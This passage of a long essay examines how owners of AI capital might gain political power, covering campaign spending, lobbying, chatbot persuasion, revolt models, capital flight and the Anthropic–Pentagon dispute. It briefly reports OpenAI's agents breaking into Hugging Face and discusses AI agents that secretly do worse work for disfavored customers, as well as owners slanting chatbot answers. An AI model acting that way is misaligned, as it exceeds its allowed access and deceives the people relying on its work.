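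A group can easily reach such a success rate by backing mostly favorites. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modeled itself, boasted of backing winners in about 92 percent of its races. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

White thinks these groups support sure winners to buy or reward loyalty, and their ads fit that explanation. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate because he "fought back against MAGA," while its Republican arm supported a Texan whom one ad called a "MAGA warrior." The two ads are unlikely to have been meant to change voters' minds about AI, but the candidates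 know who paid for them.

Money probably buys more influence in primaries than in general elections, because few people vote in primaries and voters can't simply choose by party. According to White's *Election results*, AI and cryptocurrency groups had achieved their aim in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, though that count includes many easy wins. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments and found that the best estimate of the effect of advertising and canvassing on whom people vote for in a general election is zero, but they did find effects in primaries and ballot measures.

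PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* finds that, across all donors, the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races (69 percent), but only 44 percent of the money backed winners. The percentages differ because donors spent modest sums backing likely winners in many races and enormous sums backing losers in a few. Neither figure measures how the money affected the results.

The largest loser was Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX and its AI business and whose spending isn't included in the $79 million. He spent more than $200 million supporting Republican Ken Paxton's bid for a Texas Senate seat, according to *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026). Paxton lost to James Talarico by about 10 points. In one ad, Talarico stood before a wall of televisions showing Musk's attack ads and accused Musk of trying to buy the election. Logan Phillips,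 an election forecaster, put Musk's spending for the election season at about $450 million, nearly six times the total for AI super PACs.

Outside groups spent $4.0 billion on House and Senate races (PaidForPolitics' *2026 races*), of which AI super PACs supplied only about 2 percent. The main pro-Trump group, MAGA Inc., spent about $471 million by itself (Greenwood, *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks*, 2026).

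### Why there is so little money in politics

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) argues that companies would give far more if donations reliably bought favorable laws. Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 elections, while the federal government spent nearly $2 trillion a year. The paper also reviews about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In three out of four tests, donations had no significant effect or appeared to have the opposite of the expected effect. The paper concludes that most donors give because they enjoy taking part, as people do when they give to a favorite cause.

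The puzzle is even larger for AI, where the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026 could exceed $9,000 for every dollar that AI super PACs spent. More political spending might not achieve much, or owners may already get most of what they want for little money. In the second case, the small sums are a poor guide to what owners could do if voters threatened their fortunes.

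Money seems to buy time with politicians. Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. A political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet with some of its members who had donated to campaigns. It told about a third of the offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices had been told the visitors were donors.

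Because the offices that learned about the donations were chosen at random, this is strong evidence that donors get better access, though not that they change anyone's vote. But a company that can explain its problem to a legislator has an advantage over a nurse who can't get a meeting, especially on technical questions where the legislator has no firm opinion.

### Lobbying for a new law or against one

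Lobbyists try to use access to officials to influence policy. MIT Technology Review reported in January 2025 that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024. This money pays people to draft amendments, supply officials with arguments, and spot clauses that would hurt their companies before they become law.

Lobbying sometimes returns far more money than companies spend on it. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) examined a one-time tax break on foreign profits that Congress passed in 2004. Companies that had lobbied for it saved about $220 for every dollar they had spent on lobbying. But the researchers chose a campaign that had succeeded, so this figure is probably much higher than the typical return on lobbying.

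*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) avoided this problem by following 98 issues sampled from lobbyists' work. The side with more money won only slightly more often. On most issues policy did not change, partly because many people can block a new law.

AI owners who oppose new rules have an easier task than those who want Congress to act, because they are defending the status quo. In 2025 AI companies' allies tried to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In November 2026 Leading the Future was still asking for a national law to override the states' rules.

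Owners did better with the White House. The Brennan Center (2025) found that much of the administration's AI policy plan echoed industry lobbyists' talking points and sidestepped harms to safety and the environment. Lobbyists may have persuaded officials, or the officials may already have agreed with them.

### Jobs on both sides of the door

Companies also hire people who used to work in government, for their knowledge or their connections. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) separated the two in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24 percent. The lobbyist still knew just as much about how laws get made, so clients must have been paying for the connection.

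Owners and investors can also take government jobs themselves. In 2025 the White House put David Sacks, a venture capitalist, in charge of AI and cryptocurrency policy. When Leading the Future launched that August, it planned to align itself with his views on regulation, according to Fortune (2025). Musk spent several months that year directing a campaign to cut federal agencies, then fell out with Trump within days of leaving. People in such jobs don't need to persuade an official, but the president can dismiss them at any time.

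The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) describes donations to Trump's inauguration as investments that produced clear "returns" in policy influence. It also reports that AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. Center for American Progress Action's *How President Trump and His Administration Are Benefiting MAGA Inc. Super PAC Donors* lists contracts, pardons and favorable regulatory decisions that donors received.

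Both organizations campaign against such giving, and a favor that follows a gift is weak evidence that the gift caused it. The Republican platform had already promised in July 2024 to repeal the previous president's executive order on AI, months before anyone could donate to the inauguration, so donors may have paid for a policy they would have gotten anyway. Or they may have paid to stay on good terms with an administration that could hurt them, in which case the donations are evidence of the government's power over owners.

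### News, feeds and chatbots

The owner of a news outlet or social network can influence people every day of the year, whereas an advertisement lasts 30 seconds and viewers know that somebody paid for it. Many owners of AI capital already control an outlet or network. Musk controls the social network X through SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg controls Facebook and Instagram, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin control YouTube. Jeff Bezos owns *The Washington Post*.

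The best older evidence concerns television. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared American towns where cable companies had added the conservative channel Fox News before the 2000 election with towns where they had not yet done so. In towns that had the channel, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more than in towns without it. This effect is small, but the 2000 election was decided by 537 votes in Florida.

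Social networks can also change opinions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier et al., 2026) describes a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned X users to see posts either selected by the network's algorithm or in chronological order. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm's selection held more conservative views on several current questions, such as the criminal investigations of Trump, but their party loyalty hadn't changed. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect, apparently because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it. The experiment doesn't show whether Musk wanted this result or the algorithm simply favored whatever kept people reading.

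Chatbots give AI companies a third kind of medium for influencing voters. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. Likely Trump voters who talked with the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved almost 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of campaign ads. Participants knew they were in a study and had agreed to discuss politics, so a chatbot that brought up an election while helping someone with a recipe might only annoy them. But more than a billion people use AI, and an owner could slant its answers without buying airtime.

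Competition limits how much owners can use newspapers and chatbots to influence politics. After Bezos stopped *The Washington Post* from endorsing Harris in October 2024, more than 250,000 people canceled their subscriptions, according to NPR. Similarly, someone who distrusts one chatbot can use another. Competition is a weaker limit if users don't notice the slant, or if the owners of all the leading chatbots want the same thing, as they might on a tax on AI fortunes.

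### Whose preferences become law

If all these channels worked well, governments should follow the rich more often than they follow everyone else. Gilens and Page (2014) tested this in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, using 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favored a particular policy change. They checked whether the government made each change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile, who earned more than nine-tenths of the population, and recorded which major interest groups were for or against the change.

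Gilens and Page found that a policy change happened about 45 percent of the time when four-fifths of affluent people supported it, and about 18 percent of the time when only one-fifth did. Once they held the views of the affluent and of interest groups constant, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference, a result newspapers reported as showing that America was an oligarchy.

Three replies used the same data to argue that the result was weaker than it looked. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the affluent and middle-income groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent, or about 98 wins to 87, a difference that chance could easily produce.

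*Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir 2015) used simulations to show that the original method can badly underestimate the influence of middle-income people, because their views are so similar to those of the rich that the two groups' effects are hard to separate. The model also explained only about 7 percent of the variation in whether laws passed.

Enns (2015) argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that income groups can disagree about a proposal and still rank proposals in a similar order. Suppose 30, 45 and 60 percent of middle-income people support three proposals, and 40, 55 and 70 percent of the affluent do. Only the affluent have a majority for the second proposal, but both groups rank the three the same way. A government that adopts the most popular proposals will therefore do much the same whichever group it listens to.

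Gilens and Page could accept all of this and still answer that getting what you want because richer people want it too isn't power. Their answer matters more for a future with labor-replacing AI than for the years they studied. Household income at the 90th percentile was about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. People at that level are mostly well-paid workers, who had good reason to agree with middle-income workers about jobs and growth. Owners who live on capital income would have less in common with people who live on government payments. Agreement on nine questions out of ten could then disappear, and the data can't show which group would get the policies it wants.

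The study also can't measure the influence of billionaires, because ordinary surveys reach almost none of them. It is better evidence about the upper tenth of the population than about the few people who control AI companies.

### Forty defeats out of 41

Voters had a more direct say about AI capital in November 2026, when 10 states held 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The measures proposed various limits on construction, and voters favored the limits in every measure except the one in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among opponents' reasons.

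The issue affected larger races too. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after campaigning on data centers and energy costs, even though cryptocurrency groups had spent $64 million to stop him. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits voters' anger over data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress. This effect is hard to prove because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms.

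State governments have also acted against AI companies. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight attorneys general did so in October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. California sued in November over the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. These cases show that officials are willing to challenge a rich company, but courts haven't decided them, so it isn't yet clear whether officials can make it change.

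These defeats are strong evidence against AI owners already controlling American politics, but weaker evidence about what they could do if they tried harder. Leading the Future finished the election with $20 million unspent and stayed out of most close races. The AI companies also disagreed with one another. In a Colorado House race, Public First's network spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans, who lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts his loss as a victory for AI money but doubts that the other AI groups would see it that way.

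Voters may also be more willing to oppose a data center in their town than to tax large fortunes, because it is easier to see who a data center affects than who a dividend affects. Proposition 40, a wealth tax in California, was behind on the morning after the election, according to Gioino.

Some of the strength that voters showed depends on their wages. A retired person's vote counts as much as an engineer's, but small donors mostly give out of their pay, and unions collect dues from people with jobs. In Phillips's forecasting model, donations from individuals are a good predictor of who will win, and outside spending is a poor one. Talarico, who beat Musk's candidate, raised more than anyone else in the country. A town whose residents earn good wages elsewhere can also afford to turn down a data center's taxes. Without those wages, the same town might vote differently, even in an honest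 election with no advertising.

### From influence to control

Owners would need to supply a much larger share of election money before their influence could become control. Suppose they supply $500 million of the $4 billion that outside groups spend on congressional races (about 13 percent). That is close to what Musk and the AI super PACs spent together, although some of Musk's money went elsewhere. If the owners' fortunes grow tenfold and they keep spending the same fraction, they will supply $5 billion of $8.5 billion (59 percent). If everyone else then gives half as much because wages have fallen, the owners' share rises to 74 percent.

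The owners of AI capital could easily afford to give ten times as much. Musk's $450 million in political donations was less than 0.1 percent of the value of his SpaceX stake at the listing price. Most other donors couldn't increase their giving tenfold, however angry they were.

More money would not be enough to win elections. Musk lost Texas by 10 points after spending more than $200 million, and spending $2 billion would give his opponent an even stronger campaign issue. Advertising has less effect as voters see more of it, and in a general election the effect may already be close to zero. Owners could have more influence in primaries, where a few million dollars can decide which candidates reach the November ballot. They could also offer politicians and officials well-paid jobs after they leave office, at a time when few other employers would be hiring.

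Owners would also have to want the same thing. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI's president funded opposing political networks, and some of their money canceled out. This split could last, since the companies compete and their leaders disagree about safety. But they were arguing about how to regulate AI, and neither network campaigned for taking away its donors' shares. Both camps might oppose a serious proposal in Congress to tax or redistribute AI capital.

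As long as voters could still remove the politicians it supported, even a united group of owners with most of the money would have influence rather than control. To get control, owners would need to make elections matter less, for example by helping to elect legislators who redraw districts, limit what citizens can put on a ballot, or stop states from regulating AI. Leading the Future wants a national law that would do the last of these. Everyone could still vote, but the state legislators whom people like Bores hope to persuade could no longer pass laws regulating AI.

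## The power to withhold work and the power to withhold capital

People without much money have often won concessions by refusing to cooperate. Workers have gone on strike, crowds have filled the streets, and soldiers have refused to shoot protesters. Owners can also refuse to cooperate, by investing in another country or turning a customer away. AI that replaces labor would weaken workers' refusals and might strengthen owners', so political power could shift even if campaign spending and election law stayed the same.

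### Why elites shared the vote

Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) concludes that fear of revolution led the elite to accept a reform that was likely to cost it so much.

An elite that fears a revolt could pay people to go home instead of giving them the vote. But unrest rarely lasts, and the elite can stop paying once the crowds have gone. Suppose a revolution would leave each poor family $5 a week better off. The elite offers $20 a week instead, but everyone knows it will pay only in years when a revolt is possible, about one in ten. The offer is worth about $2 a week on average, so the families do better by revolting while they can. With the vote, they can tax the elite every year without having to trust its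 promises.

By the same arithmetic, if a revolt were possible every second year, the offer would be worth about $10 a week, and the elite could keep power by paying it. A well-organized working class may therefore get welfare instead of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this is one reason Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the nineteenth century, responded with a welfare state.

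They accept that the vote also spread because elites' values changed, rival factions wanted new supporters, and the middle class pushed for reform. These causes mattered especially when women gained the vote. But they think the threat of revolution mattered most in extending the vote to poorer people in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

### When a revolt is worth its cost

Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, a book from 2006, begin with a very simple model of the decision to revolt. The elite receives a fraction θ of all income, so everyone else receives 1 − θ. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys a fraction μ of the economy, and the citizens divide the remaining 1 − μ among themselves. They gain if 1 − μ is larger than 1 − θ, which means:

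θ > μ

Revolt is worthwhile only if the elite's share of income exceeds the fraction of wealth that the revolt would destroy. If total income is 100, a few cases look like this:

| Elite's share (θ) | Destroyed by revolt (μ) | Citizens receive now | Citizens receive after a revolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| 60% | 90% | 40 | 10 |
| 95% | 90% | 5 | 10 |
| 95% | 97% | 5 | 3 |

AI would probably raise both the elite's share of income and μ, the destructiveness of a revolt. The elite's share grows when income moves from wages to capital. Revolt becomes more destructive if the government can answer it with armed drones, or if the fighting wrecks chip factories that take years to rebuild. Acemoglu and Robinson also use μ loosely for the difficulty of organizing a revolt, which AI surveillance would increase. People could therefore have more reason to revolt but less ability to,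 and we can't tell from the theory which change would be larger.

The assumption that revolts always succeed is too generous. If a failed revolt leaves the citizens with nothing, revolting is worthwhile for them only if the chance of success exceeds (1 − θ) ÷ (1 − μ). When a revolt would destroy 40 percent of the economy (μ = 0.4) and the elite receives 60 percent of income (θ = 0.6), this threshold is 67 percent. When the elite receives 95 percent, it falls to about 8 percent, so in this model extreme inequality can make a revolt worth trying even if it will probably fail.

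But the calculation counts income and leaves out both the risk of dying and how well people live before they revolt. In an economy 20 times larger than today's, 5 percent of income would buy as much as the whole economy produces now. People who live comfortably on that may not risk their lives to double it.

Even people who want a revolution usually prefer that others fight it, because everyone benefits if it succeeds, including those who stayed at home. Revolutionary groups deal with this by appealing to ideology, rewarding participants, or withholding the gains from those who don't take part. Vietnam's Communists believed in collective farming, but they gave private plots to peasants who cooperated because they feared losing the peasants' support. Where the Communists had redistributed land, peasants commonly went out of their way to warn them of French soldiers.

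AI capital would make a poor reward of this kind because nobody can do much with a thousandth of a data center, whereas a peasant who receives a rice field can farm it at once. Rebel leaders could promise their followers a share of the data center's future income, but the followers would have to trust that promise, as they once had to trust the elite's promises.

### Whether democracy would outlast its causes

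If elites shared power because they needed workers and feared crowds, they might take it back once they no longer did either. Trammell and Patel cite Ben Garfinkel, who studies the politics of AI, for this argument. Garfinkel observes that nearly all states were dictatorships for about 5,000 years, and that democracy has been common for only about 200. Industry helped it spread, because riots did more damage to factories than to farms and mass armies gave weapons to ordinary men. Owners also had less to fear from voters, because a car factory is harder to divide up than an estate. Automation would remove most of these conditions, so Garfinkel expects democracy to decline, though he isn't very confident in any one theory of why it arose. Von Knebel (2026) has since brought the argument into the academic literature with *Tearing at the Seams?*, and also thinks that modern democracies depend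 on an unusual set of conditions.

Two centuries is a short record for predicting the next thousand years, and a custom can outlive its original cause. The argument also depends on its explanation being right. If women won the vote mainly because values changed and parties wanted their support, automation wouldn't directly undo the reasons women can vote.

In an existing democracy, the elite would also have to take the vote away, which is harder than refusing to grant it. Acemoglu and Robinson find that democracies are more fragile when inequality is high and the elite's assets are easy to tax. Tech Policy Press makes the related point that elites have more to lose from majority rule in more unequal societies. AI would probably increase inequality. But if AI capital can move abroad, it is harder to tax than land, so its owners might find democracy tolerable.

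Taking away the vote also requires people to enforce the decision, and soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse. Trammell and Patel warn that a robotic military would obey orders even without any popular support. This is probably AI's most serious threat to democracy, because it would remove the possibility of refusal, a safeguard that has never depended on anyone's wages.

Trammell and Patel still think people can preserve democracy on purpose. They compare it to physical fitness, which was once a by-product of work. When work became less physical, many people gained weight, but the remedy was to go to the gym rather than return to farming. The comparison is encouraging only up to a point, because nobody profits much when a neighbor skips the gym, but a ruling group profits when citizens stop defending their rights.

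### Staff as a check on AI companies

For now, the owners of AI companies need the people who build the models. OpenAI's staff showed this in November 2023, when their threat to leave for Microsoft brought Sam Altman back as chief executive. They had this power because few people could have replaced them and a rich competitor wanted to hire them. But they used it against the board that oversaw Altman, which shows that employees who can restrain a company's leaders can also help them escape other restraints.

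In July 2026, staff at several companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about slowing down AI development. It had 1,134 signatures when it appeared (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and over 1,200 a day later (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In the letter, the signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. They ask nothing of their employers and don't threaten to strike.

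The letter's signers also included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI supported the letter's aim in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Staff and management were asking for the same thing, so the letter isn't evidence of what would happen if they disagreed.

The letter does explain why employees at a single company would find it hard to slow AI down. Each company is under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If Anthropic's researchers stopped work for a month, OpenAI and Google would gain a month on them. Researchers would need to stop at all the leading companies, and probably in China too. OpenAI did pause some training that summer, but Altman said it was forced to because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum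 grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The letter also warns that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which is the signers' own work. The signers' power might grow before it disappears. If AI did 95 percent of a laboratory's research and people did an essential 5 percent, a walkout could still stop all of it. Like the wage premium in Restrepo's model, that power would vanish suddenly once AI could do the last 5 percent. Employees could still tell the public what their company was doing after that, but only if the company kept people close enough to its systems to know.

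People outside AI companies can withhold information instead of work. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers and artists bargain as groups over how AI companies use what they produce. A reporter has little power alone, because anyone can copy an article once it is published. A large group could set terms, and Vincent, Prewitt and Li ask governments to make clear that antitrust law allows this.

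The plan could earn these groups money while AI companies still need new information from people. It would have the same weakness as a revolution, since each newspaper would do best by selling its own archive while the others held out. Labor-replacing AI could also do most reporting and research itself. People would still be the only source for some facts about their own lives and tastes, but most people already trade those facts for a free service.

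### Why governments court investors

Owners of capital can influence governments without campaign money or lobbyists, as the political scientist Charles Lindblom described in *Politics and Markets* (1977). Officials want growth and jobs, but in a market economy they can't order private companies to invest. If a new law makes investment less attractive, companies invest less, people lose their jobs, and voters blame the government. Political scientists call this structural power. Each owner only has to look after their own money, and officials who foresee the result will avoid passing the law.

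Suppose a government considers a tax that would raise $10 billion a year but expects companies to respond by canceling projects that would have generated $12 billion a year in other taxes. It will probably drop the plan before anyone complains, and an observer who counted only donations and meetings would find no sign of the companies' influence.

AI could weaken the power to withhold capital, because in Lindblom's account that power depends heavily on jobs. A fully automated data center employs hardly anyone, so voters lose few jobs when its owner builds somewhere else. The towns that voted against data centers in November 2026 evidently did not fear losing the investment.

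But governments would rely on AI companies for taxes once wages fell, and Carvalho thinks this would give the companies influence over public spending. Voters who no longer feared losing their jobs might instead fear losing their government payments, which would make them just as cautious about driving investors away.

### How fast capital can leave

The threat to invest elsewhere is stronger if owners can carry it out quickly. Most equipment never moves, but companies have to replace it every decade or two and can put the replacement in another country. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one country raises its taxes, the investor puts all new investment into the other. They estimate that the low-tax country will have twice as much of this capital after around a decade if returns are 5 percent a year, and within one year if returns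 are 100 percent.

Those figures assume that existing equipment keeps its value. If r is the yearly return after replacement costs and d is the fraction of value that equipment loses each year, the number of years t follows from:

((1 + r) ÷ (1 − d))^t = 1.5

Albrecht's figure for AI hardware was a loss of 30 percent a year, which changes the result a great deal:

| Yearly return | Equipment keeps its value | Equipment loses 30% a year |
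|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 2 years | 9 months |
| 100% | 7 months | 5 months |

At a 5 percent return, $100 million of hardware in each country becomes $70 million in the high-tax country and $140 million in the other after one year. Owners of AI hardware may therefore be able to make a serious threat long before AI produces extraordinary growth, because they have to keep buying new chips.

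Companies now hesitate to move partly because skilled workers are hard to find in many places. If machines did the work, a factory could operate almost anywhere with enough resources. Trammell and Patel mention American companies building data centers in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states, which have plenty of oil but no special advantage in labor. Eventually, owners might operate in international waters or outer space, where no government can tax them.

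Governments have changed policy in response to much slower departures than these. Carvalho cites France, which raised its top income tax rates steeply in 2013. High earners left, the policy raised little money, and the government abandoned it in 2014. Trammell and Patel believe mobility is also probably the main reason governments already tax capital income at lower rates than wages.

Capital is less mobile when it depends on a site. A company can send next year's chips abroad only if it has a building and a power supply for them there, and permission to export them. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, and it could use similar rules to keep AI capital at home. A large country can also charge companies for access to its market, wherever they keep their machines.

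Small tax havens are easy to punish today because their economies are small. Trammell and Patel fear that this would change if growth came from capital alone. A country that attracted most of the world's capital might outgrow all others combined, and other countries would then hesitate to impose sanctions on it.

### Cutting off a country or a rival

AI companies could also withhold the services of their capital without moving it. Carvalho argues that if a few of them supplied much of the world's mental work, they could launch the equivalent of "national strikes" against countries. They could also deny their best models to a disfavored company, or supply it with AI agents that secretly did worse work, which the company might never be able to prove.

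How much an AI company can demand depends on the customer's next-best option, as it did for the bakers. Suppose the leading models add $100 billion a year to a country's output, and the best free model would add $90 billion. Losing access to the leading models would cost the country $10 billion a year, plus the cost of switching, so it should refuse any demand that would cost more. But the country still needs computers to run the free model. If they are all abroad and their owners join the boycott, it could lose the full $100 billion.

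Carvalho accepts that the threat largely disappears if advanced AI is cheap to develop and run, because every country could then have its own. He considered this more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong free model in January 2025, but he still thought the most advanced uses might require enormous computing power.

The companies would also have to act together. If Anthropic refused to serve Brazil, OpenAI would gain a large customer. The US government could order all American companies to stop serving Brazil, but that power would belong more to the government than to the owners.

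### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested these claims. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes," Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports.

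According to a court opinion cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept. The company refused on the 26th.

The government could withhold much more than one contract. Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. In March the Pentagon formally declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic said the government's actions could cost it "hundreds of millions of dollars" in the near term.

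Anthropic could withhold Claude, or at least certain uses of it. The Justice Department argued that this risked disabling military systems during operations, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Pentagon said it couldn't let a private company dictate how it used its tools in a national security emergency, S&P Global reported. That is a reasonable concern, whatever one thinks of Anthropic's two limits, because voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive as they can a president.

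The courts split over the Pentagon's label for Anthropic. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked it temporarily in March (The Week, *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*) and permanently on 27 August. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process (MeriTalk). She also ruled that the government may not impose "sweeping penalties" mainly because a company criticized its views (Fortune, 2026).

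A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate label under a different law, by two votes to one. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing military work, and to guard against that. It did not find that Anthropic had done so. The Pentagon's fear resembles Carvalho's worry about AI agents that secretly underperform.

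Anthropic kept its limits and lost the military as a customer. The Pentagon could do without Claude because other companies sold similar models. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take on the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Nearly a thousand of their employees urged them to resist the military's pressure.

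Switching still took time. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that, according to a government lawyer, the Pentagon intended to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September, about seven months after the refusal. If there had been no comparable model on the market, the Pentagon might have had to choose between Anthropic's terms and a serious loss of capability, or it might have tried to take control of the company.

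Anthropic could easily do without the contract. With revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, it took in $200 million in little more than a day. The wider penalties could have hurt it far more, but it could challenge them in court. The company completed a record stock market listing in November.

The dispute supports a modest version of Carvalho's claim. An AI company can refuse a powerful government and survive, at least where judges are independent. But Anthropic couldn't make the Pentagon accept its terms, and the industry did not unite behind it. A small country with no AI company of its own, and no contracts that mattered to Anthropic, would have been in a much weaker position than the Pentagon.

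The uses Anthropic refused would also make it harder for citizens to resist their government. In this case, a company's power to withhold its product may have protected the public. But the public had no part in the decision, and the protection lasts only until a competitor accepts the contract.

### Support for people who don't work

People who lose the power to strike may still have an income. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) point out that nearly every rich country already spends heavily on people who can earn little by working, above all old people, but also disabled people and the very poor. They think it may be too fatalistic to assume that such payments will stop once most people are in that position.

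The payments could continue even if only the rich paid taxes. If one rich person didn't pay, the others' taxes would fund the courts that force that person to. Each of the others would keep paying because the courts would do the same to them, so the arrangement doesn't require anyone to fear the poor.

Pensioners are an imperfect example because they vote in large numbers and today's taxpayers expect to be old themselves one day, whereas few owners of AI capital would expect to need a basic income. Disabled and destitute people are a better comparison, because governments support them even though most could never have threatened to strike. But they are a minority in an economy that still needs most other people to work, and many workers know that an accident could put them in the same position.

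Growth would also make support a smaller burden, as Laine allowed, so owners would have less reason to fight over the cost. Oman's rulers kept paying for generous services after the rebels had gone, so habit may help keep support in place. Still, Trammell and Ho concede that a shock, or a new bargain among the wealthy, could upset such arrangements. People who depended on the support would have little say in that bargain unless their votes still counted.

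### The power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel count the ability to destroy as another source of power, one that doesn't depend on having a job. They note that AI may make it easier for individuals to cause enormous harm, for example by engineering biological weapons. A disgruntled worker could then threaten to release a virus unless the rich paid him $100,000 a year. They don't recommend this. They want people to have enough power to demand a say in the law, but hopefully not enough to devastate the world.

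Acemoglu and Robinson explain why the most extreme threats tend to fail. In their example, citizens threaten to blow up the world, themselves included, unless the elite gives them all its money. The elite refuses because it knows that the citizens, if they had to choose between getting nothing and dying, would choose to live.

A strike is a much more believable threat than releasing a virus. In a strike, a worker loses a day's pay, the owner loses a day's production, and both can return to normal the next morning. Releasing a virus could kill the person who released it and millions of others, so the threat would work best for people reckless enough to carry it out. That would be a terrible way to distribute power, and it would give the government a strong reason to monitor everyone.

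Trammell and Ho consider a safer substitute, in which each citizen would own some valuable equipment fitted with a device for directing it or shutting it down. Shutting it down would work rather like a strike, because citizens would lose a day's income and could turn the equipment back on afterward. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish, and that devices able to destroy critical infrastructure would carry immense risks if governments introduced them badly.

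A shutdown would put pressure on other owners only if they needed those particular machines. If citizens controlled 30 percent of the data centers and the rest had enough spare capacity to take over their work, the citizens would lose income without affecting anyone else. The other owners would have to negotiate within hours if citizens instead controlled 30 percent of the power stations and there was no spare electricity. The device would also have to keep working when the government or the other owners had strong reasons to disable it. Trammell and Ho expect technology to create more options of this kind, but warn that the number of politically feasible ones may eventually start to shrink.

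## Spreading the income or spreading the ownership

A government could respond to falling wages by giving everyone money, or by giving everyone part of the capital that earns it. A family might be equally comfortable next year under either policy, but the policies differ in what the family could do if the payments stopped and in who would run the AI companies.

### From gifts to off switches

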